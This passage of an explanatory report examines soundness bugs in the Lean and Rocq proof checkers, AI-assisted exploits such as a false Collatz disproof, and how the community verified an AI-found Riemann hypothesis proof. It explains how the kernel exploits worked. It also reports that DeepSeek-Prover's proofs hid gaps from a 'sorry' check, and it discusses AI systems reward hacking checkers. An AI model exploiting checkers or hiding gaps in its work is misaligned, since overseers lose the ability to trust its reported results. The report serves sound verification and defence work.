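2. Applying d to itself gives a proof of False.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together describe a function from proofs of D to proofs of False. This function is a proof of "D implies False", and so a proof of D. Call it e.
4. Applying e to itself gives a proof of False that no longer depends on any supposition.

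Rocq 9.2.0 fixed this fault. Red Hat (2026) records another guard fault, which arises when several functions call one another and Rocq classifies a parameter as unchanging without examining all the calls between them. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes a third, in which the guard checker relies on type information that a rewriting step has made out of date.

The remaining two involve modules. Rocq users can switch off the universe check inside a module, and the setting should end with the module. According to Red Hat, Rocq restored the setting, but the kernel kept a second copy that stayed off. Rocq therefore showed the check as on while the kernel still accepted forbidden types.

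The other module fault affects Print Assumptions, the command that lists what a theorem depends on. A module can prove False with the universe check off, and Rocq sometimes loses the record that the check was off when it copies the proof elsewhere. As VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* explains, Print Assumptions then reports that the theorem assumes nothing. A separate program, coqchk, rejects the compiled file. Rocq's developers had not fixed the fault and rated the risk as moderate for people who don't run coqchk.

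### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure eventually reaches 1 from any positive whole number. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In July 2026 the conjecture was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

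On 25 July Ramana Kumar, one of the developers of Candle, published a Lean repository, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove it. The disproof passed the usual checks. It contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof, and Lean reported that it used no axioms. The independent checker nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust, also accepted it.

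Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a fault in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of False. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the team pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Lean 4.32.2, released the same day, included the fix, so Brossard was mistaken in telling users on 2 August that no stable release contained it.

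The fault was in the code for nested inductive types. A type is nested if its elements contain lists, or similar containers, of other elements of the same type. An example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles such a declaration by turning it into a simpler one:

1. It makes a special copy of the list type that can hold only these trees.
2. It declares the tree type and the copy together, each defined with the help of the other.
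3. It checks this pair and generates the recursors.
4. It translates the result back, so that users work with ordinary lists.

The containers in such a declaration can have parameters, and a parameter is a "phantom" if nothing stored in the container mentions it. For example, a box might hold one tree and have a label as a parameter that its contents never mention. The special copy of the box that the kernel makes in step 1 doesn't need the label, so it leaves the label out. Step 3 therefore checks a declaration without the label, and step 4 puts the label back. The kernel never checked the label itself, so an attacker could put an expression there that broke the typing rules, and the kernel would approve the whole declaration. The fix adds a check of these arguments.

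One badly typed expression is enough to undermine the system, because the kernel uses types to distinguish proofs from other objects. The forbidden expression in Kumar's repository was a projection, which takes a particular field out of a record. For example, one kind of record might hold a number and a proof that the number is even, so taking the second field gives a proof of evenness. If the kernel allows the same projection on a different kind of record, whose second field is another number, it will classify that number as a proof. The actual derivation of False was more elaborate but depended on the same confusion.

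Nanoda did check the phantom arguments in nested types, but it failed to check that the record type named in a projection matched the record. Jeremy Chen had reported this unrelated bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, but the older version still accepted the Collatz repository. Since Lean's kernel never inspected the phantom arguments, the author of an exploit could put any expression there that nanoda wrongly accepted. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) lists the projection check as missing from Lean's own kernel too, which differs from de Moura's account.

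Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, provided that users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. This is more reassuring about accidents than about an attacker, who can study both programs and look for a pair of bugs that one false proof can exploit.

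An ordinary Lean user could not have triggered the fault by accident, because Lean's front end checks the phantom arguments and rejects bad ones. But Lean also allows metaprogramming, in which a user's program constructs a declaration and sends it directly to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting this feature, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files or alter the computer's memory. The front end was never part of the trusted base, so the kernel itself has to reject bad declarations.

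Brossard's demonstration proved 0 = 1 with Lean's strictest checking switched on, and the official kernel accepted the proof again when rerun on the finished file. Brossard argued that an attacker could hide such a proof in a library that other projects import, and that a company that had used Lean proofs as evidence to certify aircraft or security software would have to recheck them with a corrected kernel before relying on them again. Most proofs would presumably pass, since they had never used the fault.

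### Three more routes to False in Lean

A few days before the Collatz affair became public, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel fault with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had allowed certain definitions to contain variables that nothing had introduced. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) covers fixes for six of them, all of which Nanoda caught. The developers classed three of the six as soundness problems and one as a possible soundness problem. They knew of no way to prove anything false with the other two.

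Selsam's next reports, from work with OpenAI's internal models, led to the three fixes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released on 14 September. Two of the faults were in the kernel's implementation of the logic, like the Collatz fault. The third was in the runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs.

| Fault | Where it was | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
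|---|---|---|
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Implementation of the logic | No |
| Wrong answer about whether a type is a proposition | Implementation of the logic | Yes |
| Overflowing reference counter | Runtime | No, since nanoda does not use Lean's runtime |

**The equality cache.** The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by calculation. Its test never treats unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes misses a true equality. For example, it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Once it had compared A with B and B with C, all three were in one group, so it could accept A and C as equal without running the test. Without those earlier comparisons, it ran the test on A and C, and the test failed.

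Either answer would have been harmless if the kernel had given it every time. The danger came from getting both during one task, as Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* demonstrates with a file from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean checkers:

1. The file declares an inductive type, and the kernel builds the recursor in two passes. One pass works out which inputs the recursor needs, and the other writes the rule for calculating with it.
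2. One of the type's constructors has an argument that counts as recursive only if a particular equality holds. In the first pass the kernel finds that it holds, so the recursor demands an induction hypothesis for this argument.
3. In the second pass the kernel finds that the equality does not hold, so the calculation rule leaves the induction hypothesis out.
4. The rule now supplies three inputs where the recursor expects four, and the next input moves into the empty place.
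5. As a result, an expression that ought to be a proposition turns, by calculation, into the type with the two values "true" and "false". Lean treats all proofs of one proposition as equal, so "true" equals "false", which is a contradiction.

Lean's kernel had this fault from at least version 4.28.0 to 4.33.0. Rechecking the exported proof with the same kernel didn't catch the error, because the kernel built the same broken recursor again. Checkers that construct the recursor in their own way rejected the file. An OpenAI agent used the flaw to produce the two proofs of False that Kang and Kim mention. The new cache stores each compared pair separately, so earlier comparisons no longer affect the result.

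Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must stop users from taking data out of a proof. For example, the proposition that some whole number is less than 2 can be proved with 0 or with 1. Lean treats these two proofs as equal, so if users could extract the number from each, they could prove that 0 = 1.

The kernel prevents this by checking whether a type is a proposition before it allows a projection. For some artificial types, the calculation got stuck before it reached an answer. The kernel should then have rejected the expression, but its code treated the type as not a proposition and skipped the safeguard. The developers also had to fix a second copy of the same code elsewhere in the kernel. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof too, although its developers had written it separately.

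Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so an input that creates billions of references can make it wrap around. The runtime may then free an object that the kernel is still using. Other data can take its place, so the kernel uses data it never checked. Selsam's report showed that an attacker could use this to prove False on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean now never frees an object whose counter has overflowed.

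No proof about the typing rules would have exposed the last fault. Gopinathan had already found a memory error in the runtime in April, as described in the kirancodes blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan was testing a verified implementation of zlib, a common file compression format, by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. The proof covered the compression program but not the runtime it ran on.

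Lean's kernel can also rely on an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic with large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases, so Lean 4.34.0 requires a newer version.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of Lean. Shortly afterwards, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a “proof” short enough to fit in a screenshot. The trick depends on a function that extracts part of a string. Lean has two versions of this function: a definition in the logic, which people use in proofs, and compiled code, which runs faster.

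The two versions disagreed when a user asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely large position. The definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole original string. A proof could use the definition to show that the piece was empty and the compiled code to show that it was not. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel was not at fault. Lean normally ignores compiled code when it checks a proof, but a command called native_decide lets a user settle a question by running compiled code. The theorem then depends on an extra axiom, which assumes that the compiled code is right. Lean shows this axiom when a user lists the axioms behind the theorem, so a careful reader would have noticed it, whereas the list of axioms for Kumar's Collatz disproof was empty. Carneiro's list of what compiled Lean programs depend on already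 included this risk.

Trail of Bits came across the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and made the two versions agree within five days.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Two days after the Collatz fix, Lawrence Paulson objected to Lean's design on his blog, Machine Logic. He argues that Lean and Rocq build inductive types or recursion into their kernels when they could derive them from simpler principles, as Isabelle and HOL Light do. He borrows a remark by Bertrand Russell, who compared postulating what one wants to theft and deriving it to honest toil. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, more than HOL Light or HOL4.

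Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, thinks people exaggerated the danger of nested inductive types. In theory, a nested type reduces to several simpler types declared together, and this always seemed plausible to him. He sees the risk in the implementation, which has "some hairy bookkeeping" (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). De Moura likewise calls the Collatz fault an implementation bug, not a flaw in the theory.

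The bugs support Breitner and de Moura on this point, since no one found an error in the logic's rules on paper in any of the Lean cases. But this doesn't answer Paulson, who objects to where the bookkeeping is done. If Isabelle's datatype package fails to track a parameter, a definition fails and its author has to try again, whereas Lean's kernel failed to track one and accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The broken recursor and the three Rocq guard faults also came from kernel code for inductive types or recursion. The overflowing counter did not, and a smaller kernel would not have prevented it, since even HOL Light, with its small kernel, depends on the runtime of its programming language.

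Paulson wondered why type theories like Lean's don't derive these features, and guessed that the reason was technical. A tool that Breitner announced later, in August, makes the obstacle clearer. It constructs any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the new type obeys the expected rules. But some of those rules hold only as theorems, which a user or program has to cite. For Lean's own inductive types, the kernel applies the same rules automatically, by calculation. Lean could therefore have a smaller kernel, but many existing proofs rely on the automatic steps and would need extra work.

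Paulson also doubts the value of storing complete proofs for other programs to check. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel missed, and nanoda had just failed in the same way as Lean. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when the first one does. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every fault in Selsam's first batch, and it also caught both exploits of the equality cache. These results contradict Paulson's generalisation, although the AI search had found the faults first.

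Another advantage of stored proofs, according to De Moura, is that a checker can examine them in a separate process, out of reach of the code that produced them. An LCF-style prover relies on its programming language for this separation, and OCaml once let users bypass it. Both designs must protect the kernel from hostile code, and a separate process looks like the stronger protection when the proof comes from an untrusted source.

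### Deliberate attacks and unprompted cheating

In these cases, people used AI to find or exploit weaknesses, or came across one while testing code. Stérin, Hulin and Selsam were looking for faults, and Trail of Bits was reviewing code. De Moura and Brossard both attribute the Collatz repository to Kumar, and neither suggests that the AI model deceived him.

It would be more worrying if an AI system asked to prove a theorem exploited the checker without telling anyone. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try this unless explicitly asked to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. He is well placed to hear of such cases, but he may have missed some.

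The ability is no longer in doubt, though. Brossard quotes de Moura's reaction to the Collatz exploit: "This is going to keep happening." The developers gave the reassurance that ordinary source code does not trigger the September faults, which require a deliberately constructed input. This is little reassurance for AI-written proofs that run to millions of lines, because nobody will read enough of them to notice a strange construction.

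Kevin Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that mathematicians have drawn opposite conclusions from all this. Some hold that a Lean proof is enough to establish a result. Others expect AI systems to "reward hack", or pass the check without doing the task, and conclude that passing Lean's check is little evidence. Buzzard thinks AI-generated Lean code can be real evidence, but only after further tests. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run those tests on them.

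## The Riemann hypothesis in Lean: how the community checked the checkers

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function ζ, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2.

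*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, containing about 17 million lines of code and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The code had no comments, and Alpöge chose not to publish the prose version, which ran past 250,000 pages. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself. Referees had no prose proof to read, so anyone who believed the result that week did so because of the checks.

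Eight days earlier, in a post on Xena, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about a Lean repository, especially an AI-written one. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof under the same four headings. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is the most detailed record of the checks.

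| Question | A failure it should catch | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | The formula is easier to prove than the real hypothesis | People read about twenty lines |
| Does the code compile? | Files are missing or contain errors | Full builds on several machines |
| Does it prove that statement? | The code gives a familiar name a new meaning | Two programs compare the theorem with a clean copy |
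| Is the proof valid? | A faulty kernel lets through a step that no rule allows | Several checkers examine the whole proof |

### Reading the statement

Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's main theorem uses it. Under this definition, the real part of s must be 1/2 whenever a complex number s meets three conditions:

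- ζ(s) = 0
- s is not a negative even whole number
- s is not 1

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time to find out what each contributes. Without the second condition, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is −2, not 1/2.

The third condition excludes the point 1. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value there, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis lacked the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The formal statement would have been trivially false if the arbitrary value had been 0, because 1 would then have counted as a zero off the line. Mathlib proves that the value isn't 0, so the condition makes no difference.

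Experts make such slips easily. Buzzard gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Such a mistake does limited damage, since a sound tool will never accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every later check. The traffic-light rule that applied only when a maintenance switch was on had this fault. Readers of the Riemann statement should therefore look hardest at the two conditions that exclude cases, though neither excludes a real counterexample.

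Alpöge also proved the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The release contains its own statements of these results, so they had received less scrutiny than Mathlib's definition. Two of them cover only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. This restriction is needed because some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, which would make the statements false.

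All of this fits into about twenty lines because Mathlib already defines the zeta function and everything it depends on. Other famous theorems and conjectures are harder to state. The company Axiom's AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

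Of the 290 OpenAI results from October that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. But a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked Lean code could wrongly conclude that its proof of the conjecture had been checked, and running a proof checker would not reveal the mistake.

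### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Compiling a large library can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code in a sandbox, because Lean files can run programs during compilation and could in theory delete a user's files.

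Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules of the Riemann hypothesis proof without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Dozens of other people reported successful builds that produced the same exported proof. One build ran in a sandbox without network access, which made it unlikely that the proof depended on a hidden download or on one computer's setup. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from its dependencies with the official copies. They were identical byte for byte, so nobody had altered the library's definition of ζ.

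But code can compile without proving anything, because Lean gives only a warning when it meets a "sorry". Test programs for AI provers therefore often search for that word. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found that this check can badly overstate a model's success. They tested three AI provers on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems based on a university mathematics competition. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appeared to solve 44 of them with a tree search and 128 attempts per problem.

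Vamshi and Yang then had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that had compiled. For 19 of the 44 proofs, the list included sorryAx, the axiom that Lean uses to fill a gap. The model had used a command called "apply?", which looks for a suitable theorem in the library. Under certain conditions this command left a gap without the usual notice, and the search for the word "sorry" missed it. The same defect appeared in 8 of the 18 proofs that the model wrote without tree search, so the tree search wasn't solely responsible. The other two provers produced no proofs with this defect.

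Nobody had asked DeepSeek's model to exploit the fault, so this is closer to unprompted cheating than the Collatz case was. It is still weaker evidence than an attack on the kernel would be, because the kernel had recorded the gap correctly and only the software around it missed it.

Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal, another is the axiom of choice, and the third makes related objects equal in a quotient. Sutherland also found no axioms declared outside Lean's core. A hidden gap would have added sorryAx to the list, and reliance on compiled code, as in the few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, would have added another axiom. The audit can't rule out a kernel fault, since the list for the Collatz disproof had no extra axioms either.

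### Comparing the theorem with a clean copy

A theorem called riemannHypothesis might not state the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could define a weaker property under the same name, or change the notation so that the displayed text looks right. Pollack worried about this with printed theorems, and 17 million lines contain many places to hide such a change.

To exclude it, the community wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and contains the five statements, with "sorry" in place of each proof. A program called comparator then checks whether the submitted theorems match those statements and which axioms they use. People can read the challenge without opening any of Alpöge's files.

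The challenge and the proof were compared in exported form. The exporter writes every definition, statement and proof into one data file, which is 61.6 gigabytes for this proof. The file contains no program for the checker to run, so malicious code in the original sources could not interfere with the checkers.

Comparator confirmed the statements and the axioms. A comparison mode of the checker con-leche also matched all five theorems. Sutherland's export of the challenge was identical to one from a separate public repository, so the two groups had tested against the same statements.

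### The verdicts and the unfinished runs

By 10 p.m. UTC on 20 November, Sutherland had run four checkers on the complete proof. A fifth, con-ron, had accepted it by 22 November.

| Checker | Language and origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++, by Lean's developers | Accepted every module by about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Rust, written separately | Accepted the export at 19:05 after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
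| con-leche | Lean, with a formal proof of its own | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations at 21:19 after just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean, closely follows the official kernel | Accepted every module by about 21:55 |
| con-ron | Rust, translated from con-leche | Accepted the export |

Some runs ended without a verdict. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because it contains a kind of inductive type they don't support. The version of lean4lean in the same release could not read a core library from Lean 4.33. A version that could read it exceeded its default step limit in five modules with heavy calculations. All five passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

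These failures don't count against the proof. A checker that declines a file has failed to reach an answer, which is the harmless kind of error. Raising a step limit lets a checker run longer without relaxing any rule. It helps that Sutherland published the failures along with the successes, because readers can tell that he didn't leave out an inconvenient result.

In their certification, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But Maier reports that by the morning of 22 November, neither the official kernel's run on the full export nor that of a more cautious "paranoid" variant had produced a verdict. The official kernel had by then accepted all the compiled modules, which contain the same proof. Checking the export would add protection against code that tampers with the checker, because the exported file is inert.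 Buzzard was waiting for the full comparator run, whose kernel stages were also unfinished.

The separate kernels mattered more than usual because some of Alpöge's code bypasses the checks in Lean's front end, leaving the kernel as its only safeguard. The front-end checks had protected ordinary users from the Collatz fault.

### A checker with its own proof

Five programs accepted the proof, which shows that they found no error in it. Con-leche offers a different kind of evidence, because it has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. On 30 July, two days after Lean's developers fixed the Collatz fault, Joachim Breitner began the work that led to Con-leche. He first tried something less ambitious, with Claude writing the code.

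Breitner's first design was a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. It assigned a set [e] to every Lean expression e. Whenever it found that e has type t, it also had to prove [e] ∈ [t], and whenever it treated e and e′ as equal, it had to prove [e] = [e′]. The program might contain bugs, but a wrong step would be rejected because it would have no valid justification.

The design worked on a large part of Mathlib but was too slow. To apply a function λx. b to an input a, the checker substitutes a for x in b. It can justify the result only after establishing that a belongs to the set of inputs the function accepts. This doesn't follow from the whole expression belonging to some set. The checker therefore had to recompute types that an ordinary checker could assume. Breitner gave up on the design after a few weeks.

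He kept one part of it, lean-inductive-models, a tool that builds any inductive type from five basic ones: equality, quotients, a type with one element, pairs and the natural numbers. He had needed it to prove that the kernel's rules for nested types hold. The tool saves a lot of work for anyone trying to interpret Lean in set theory, because they can start from these five types instead of every declaration a user might write. Breitner describes the abandoned checker as a crucial step towards con-leche because it led to this tool.

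Con-leche does not have to justify every step while it runs, because a general theorem covers all its runs. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, along lines that Mario Carneiro had worked out for Lean's logic. It follows that con-leche can't accept a proof of False:

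1. Suppose it accepted such a proof, p.
2. By the theorem there is a model, and in that model [p] ∈ [False].
3. The model interprets False as the empty set, because a false proposition has no proofs.
4. The empty set has no elements, so p cannot exist.

This rules out both a flaw in the logic and a programming mistake in con-leche's checking algorithm, if the proof is correct and its assumptions hold. The extra assurance doesn't make checking slower. Con-leche needs 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

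### What the proof of con-leche assumes

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable, as it did for HOL Light and Candle. For Lean's logic, the matching set theory is ZFC, the standard one, plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual constructions. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when this set theory is.

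In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Mamino (2026) proves a closer connection for second-order arithmetic, whose statements are about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean can prove such a statement exactly when the extended set theory can. A mathematician who accepts the set theory therefore has no additional reason to doubt an arithmetical theorem proved in Lean's logic.

A person who doubts that inaccessible cardinals exist can still accept the Riemann hypothesis result, as long as the axioms do not contradict each other. The hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which sets an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of every whole number above 5,040. If the hypothesis were false, the divisor sum of some number would exceed that limit, and a finite calculation could confirm it. A consistent logic that includes ordinary arithmetic could not then prove that no such number exists,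 by the same argument that applied to the traffic light. Volunteers have combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal derivation of Robin's inequality, and Maier reports that the combination passed a full comparator run.

Con-leche also depends on the compiler that turns it into machine code and on Lean's runtime, where an overflowing counter had caused one of the September faults. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, helped to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura thinks that any remaining fault in con-leche is most likely in Lean's compiler, runtime or library for large numbers, and that Rust is very unlikely to have the same fault.

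### Can the official kernel vouch for con-leche?

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. People wanted a verified checker because that kernel had accepted false proofs, so the argument appears circular.

The circularity is real, but as with Candle and HOL4, a false result requires two errors. Con-leche must have a flaw that this particular proof triggers, and the official kernel must have accepted an invalid proof that the flaw doesn't exist. A kernel bug alone would make the proof about con-leche worthless, but it wouldn't introduce a flaw into con-leche, which would still be as reliable as any other carefully written program.

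Honest authors rarely trigger a soundness bug, but that is less reassuring for con-leche than for Candle, because AI wrote con-leche's proof, while Candle's developers wrote theirs themselves. A better answer would be to check con-leche's own proof with nanoda and other checkers. That proof is an ordinary Lean development, so they could check it in exported form, and it would no longer depend on the official kernel alone.

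Lean4lean may eventually provide another route. Carneiro has been working for years on a proof that Lean4lean implements Lean's logic correctly and that the logic is consistent. In August the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types. Breitner mentions rumours in December that AI had completed the theory, but nothing had been published.

### Independence among the checkers

Multiplying the error rates of several proof checkers does not give a trustworthy estimate of the chance that they all accept a false proof. For example, if each of five checkers had a one in a hundred chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance that all five accepted it would be one in ten billion.

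In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification, for an imaginary anti-missile system, and ran every program on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but more than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more often than if their errors had been independent. Programmers who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem hard and make mistakes there.

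Lean's checkers have shown the same pattern. Nanoda shared the official kernel's September fault involving propositions. De Moura explains that Lean4lean had the Collatz fault because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel.

The five programs that accepted the Riemann proof amount to about three separate designs, because Lean4lean follows the official kernel and con-ron follows con-leche. The copies are written in different languages from the originals, so they protect against faults in a compiler or runtime, but they offer little protection against a shared misunderstanding of the rules. Con-leche's formal proof addresses that kind of error directly, so it helps more here than another unverified checker would.

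The people and models involved also overlap. Claude helped find the Riemann proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks. A systematic blind spot in the model, or a deliberate attempt to deceive, could in principle affect all three pieces of work. But Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, the official kernel accepted the proof, and dozens of people reproduced the export. Sutherland also published logs, file fingerprints and instructions for repeating the main checks, so nobody has to rely on an AI model's account of what happened. Con-leche's proof and these separate acceptances make the case for the theorem very strong, although nobody can reliably estimate the probability of error.

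### Does automated checking only move the bottleneck?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and the late Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse. DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's October release in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They contend that automated checking only "shifts the trust bottleneck" to complex software that AI systems have already managed to exploit. They add that somebody must still check the definitions and the checker, and that an unreadable proof teaches mathematicians nothing.

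Their point about definitions is correct, and Buzzard makes it too, but it matters much more for some theorems than for others. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to read about twenty lines, which built on a library that many people had already examined. A reader of the simple-groups proof has to read thousands of lines of definitions that perhaps no one has checked.

They are less convincing about the software. They include the language model's reasoning among the things a mathematician must trust, but a valid proof of the right statement is valid wherever it came from. They also attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to blind spots it shared with the kernel, whereas de Moura traced it to two unrelated bugs. Several programs can check the same file, and a fault in one need not affect the others, although the chain of trust never ends, since every checker depends on a compiler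 and a processor.

The practitioners don't promise certainty either. None of them was answering DeMillo and Lipton directly, but their views are relevant to the dispute. De Moura concedes that con-leche is "not bulletproof", and Lean now comes with a command that runs several checkers in a sandbox and reports whether they agree. Breitner wanted a verified checker because he agrees that adding more checkers was no longer enough once AI became good at finding bugs. Hales disagrees with the critics about what proofs are for. He values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and a formal proof can provide these even if few people enjoy reading it.

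In this case, formal checking left people much less to check themselves. A referee reading the prose version at 100 pages a day would need nearly seven years. With the Lean version, people could concentrate on a short statement and a few programs, and the same programs can check thousands of other theorems.

DeMillo and Lipton are largely right about understanding, however. Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Some of the work of explaining it began at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and identifies one hard estimate from which the rest follows by well-understood steps. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a shorter version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines in its compact edition. Sutherland checked that version too, but warned that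 it uses a different version of Mathlib and that he hadn't formally proved the two sets of definitions equivalent.

Results may still arrive faster than people can review them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of AI agents work on problems in optimisation and physical science for several weeks and estimated that fully reviewing the output would take them months. Size also limits machine checking. One Lean repository already exceeds 50 million lines, and some people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura acknowledges that the current method of exporting a whole development for outside checkers won't work at that size, and Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on checkers that can process a library in stages.

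## SAT and SMT solvers: checking each answer instead of trusting the solver

Users of program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus avoid most of the proof-writing that a proof assistant requires. These verifiers send the hard questions to an automatic solver and normally accept its one-word answer without a proof. The solver, a very large program, therefore becomes part of the trusted base.

### What the solvers decide

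A SAT solver (from "satisfiability") takes a list of clauses and decides whether some assignment of true or false to their variables makes every clause true. Each clause consists of variables or their negations joined by "or". For example, "x or y" and "not x or y" are satisfiable together, because setting y to true makes both true.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver also handles statements about numbers, arrays and other data. If x is an integer, the solver returns "sat" for x > 3 and "unsat" for the pair x > 0 and x < 0. Program verifiers mostly use the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5.

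A "sat" answer is easy to check because the solver supplies a solution, such as x = 4, that anyone can substitute into the formula. An "unsat" answer means that no combination of values satisfies the formula. A formula with 100 true-or-false variables has about 10³⁰ combinations, and the answer alone gives a user no evidence to check.

Verifiers prove a property by having a solver search for a counterexample, so they depend on "unsat" results. For the traffic light, the solver would check whether the controller can go from a state with at most one green light to a state with two. "Unsat" means that no step breaks the invariant. For the faulty controller U, the solver would return "sat" and the bad step.

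Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, give an example from Verus. A function goes through a list of numbers and keeps an upper bound, which it raises whenever it meets a larger number. The programmer supplies the invariant that the bound is at least as large as every number seen so far. To check that one pass through the loop preserves this, Verus sends the solver a query with three parts:

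- The invariant holds before position i.
- The new bound is the larger of the old bound and the number at i.
- Some number at a position j, no later than i, exceeds the new bound.

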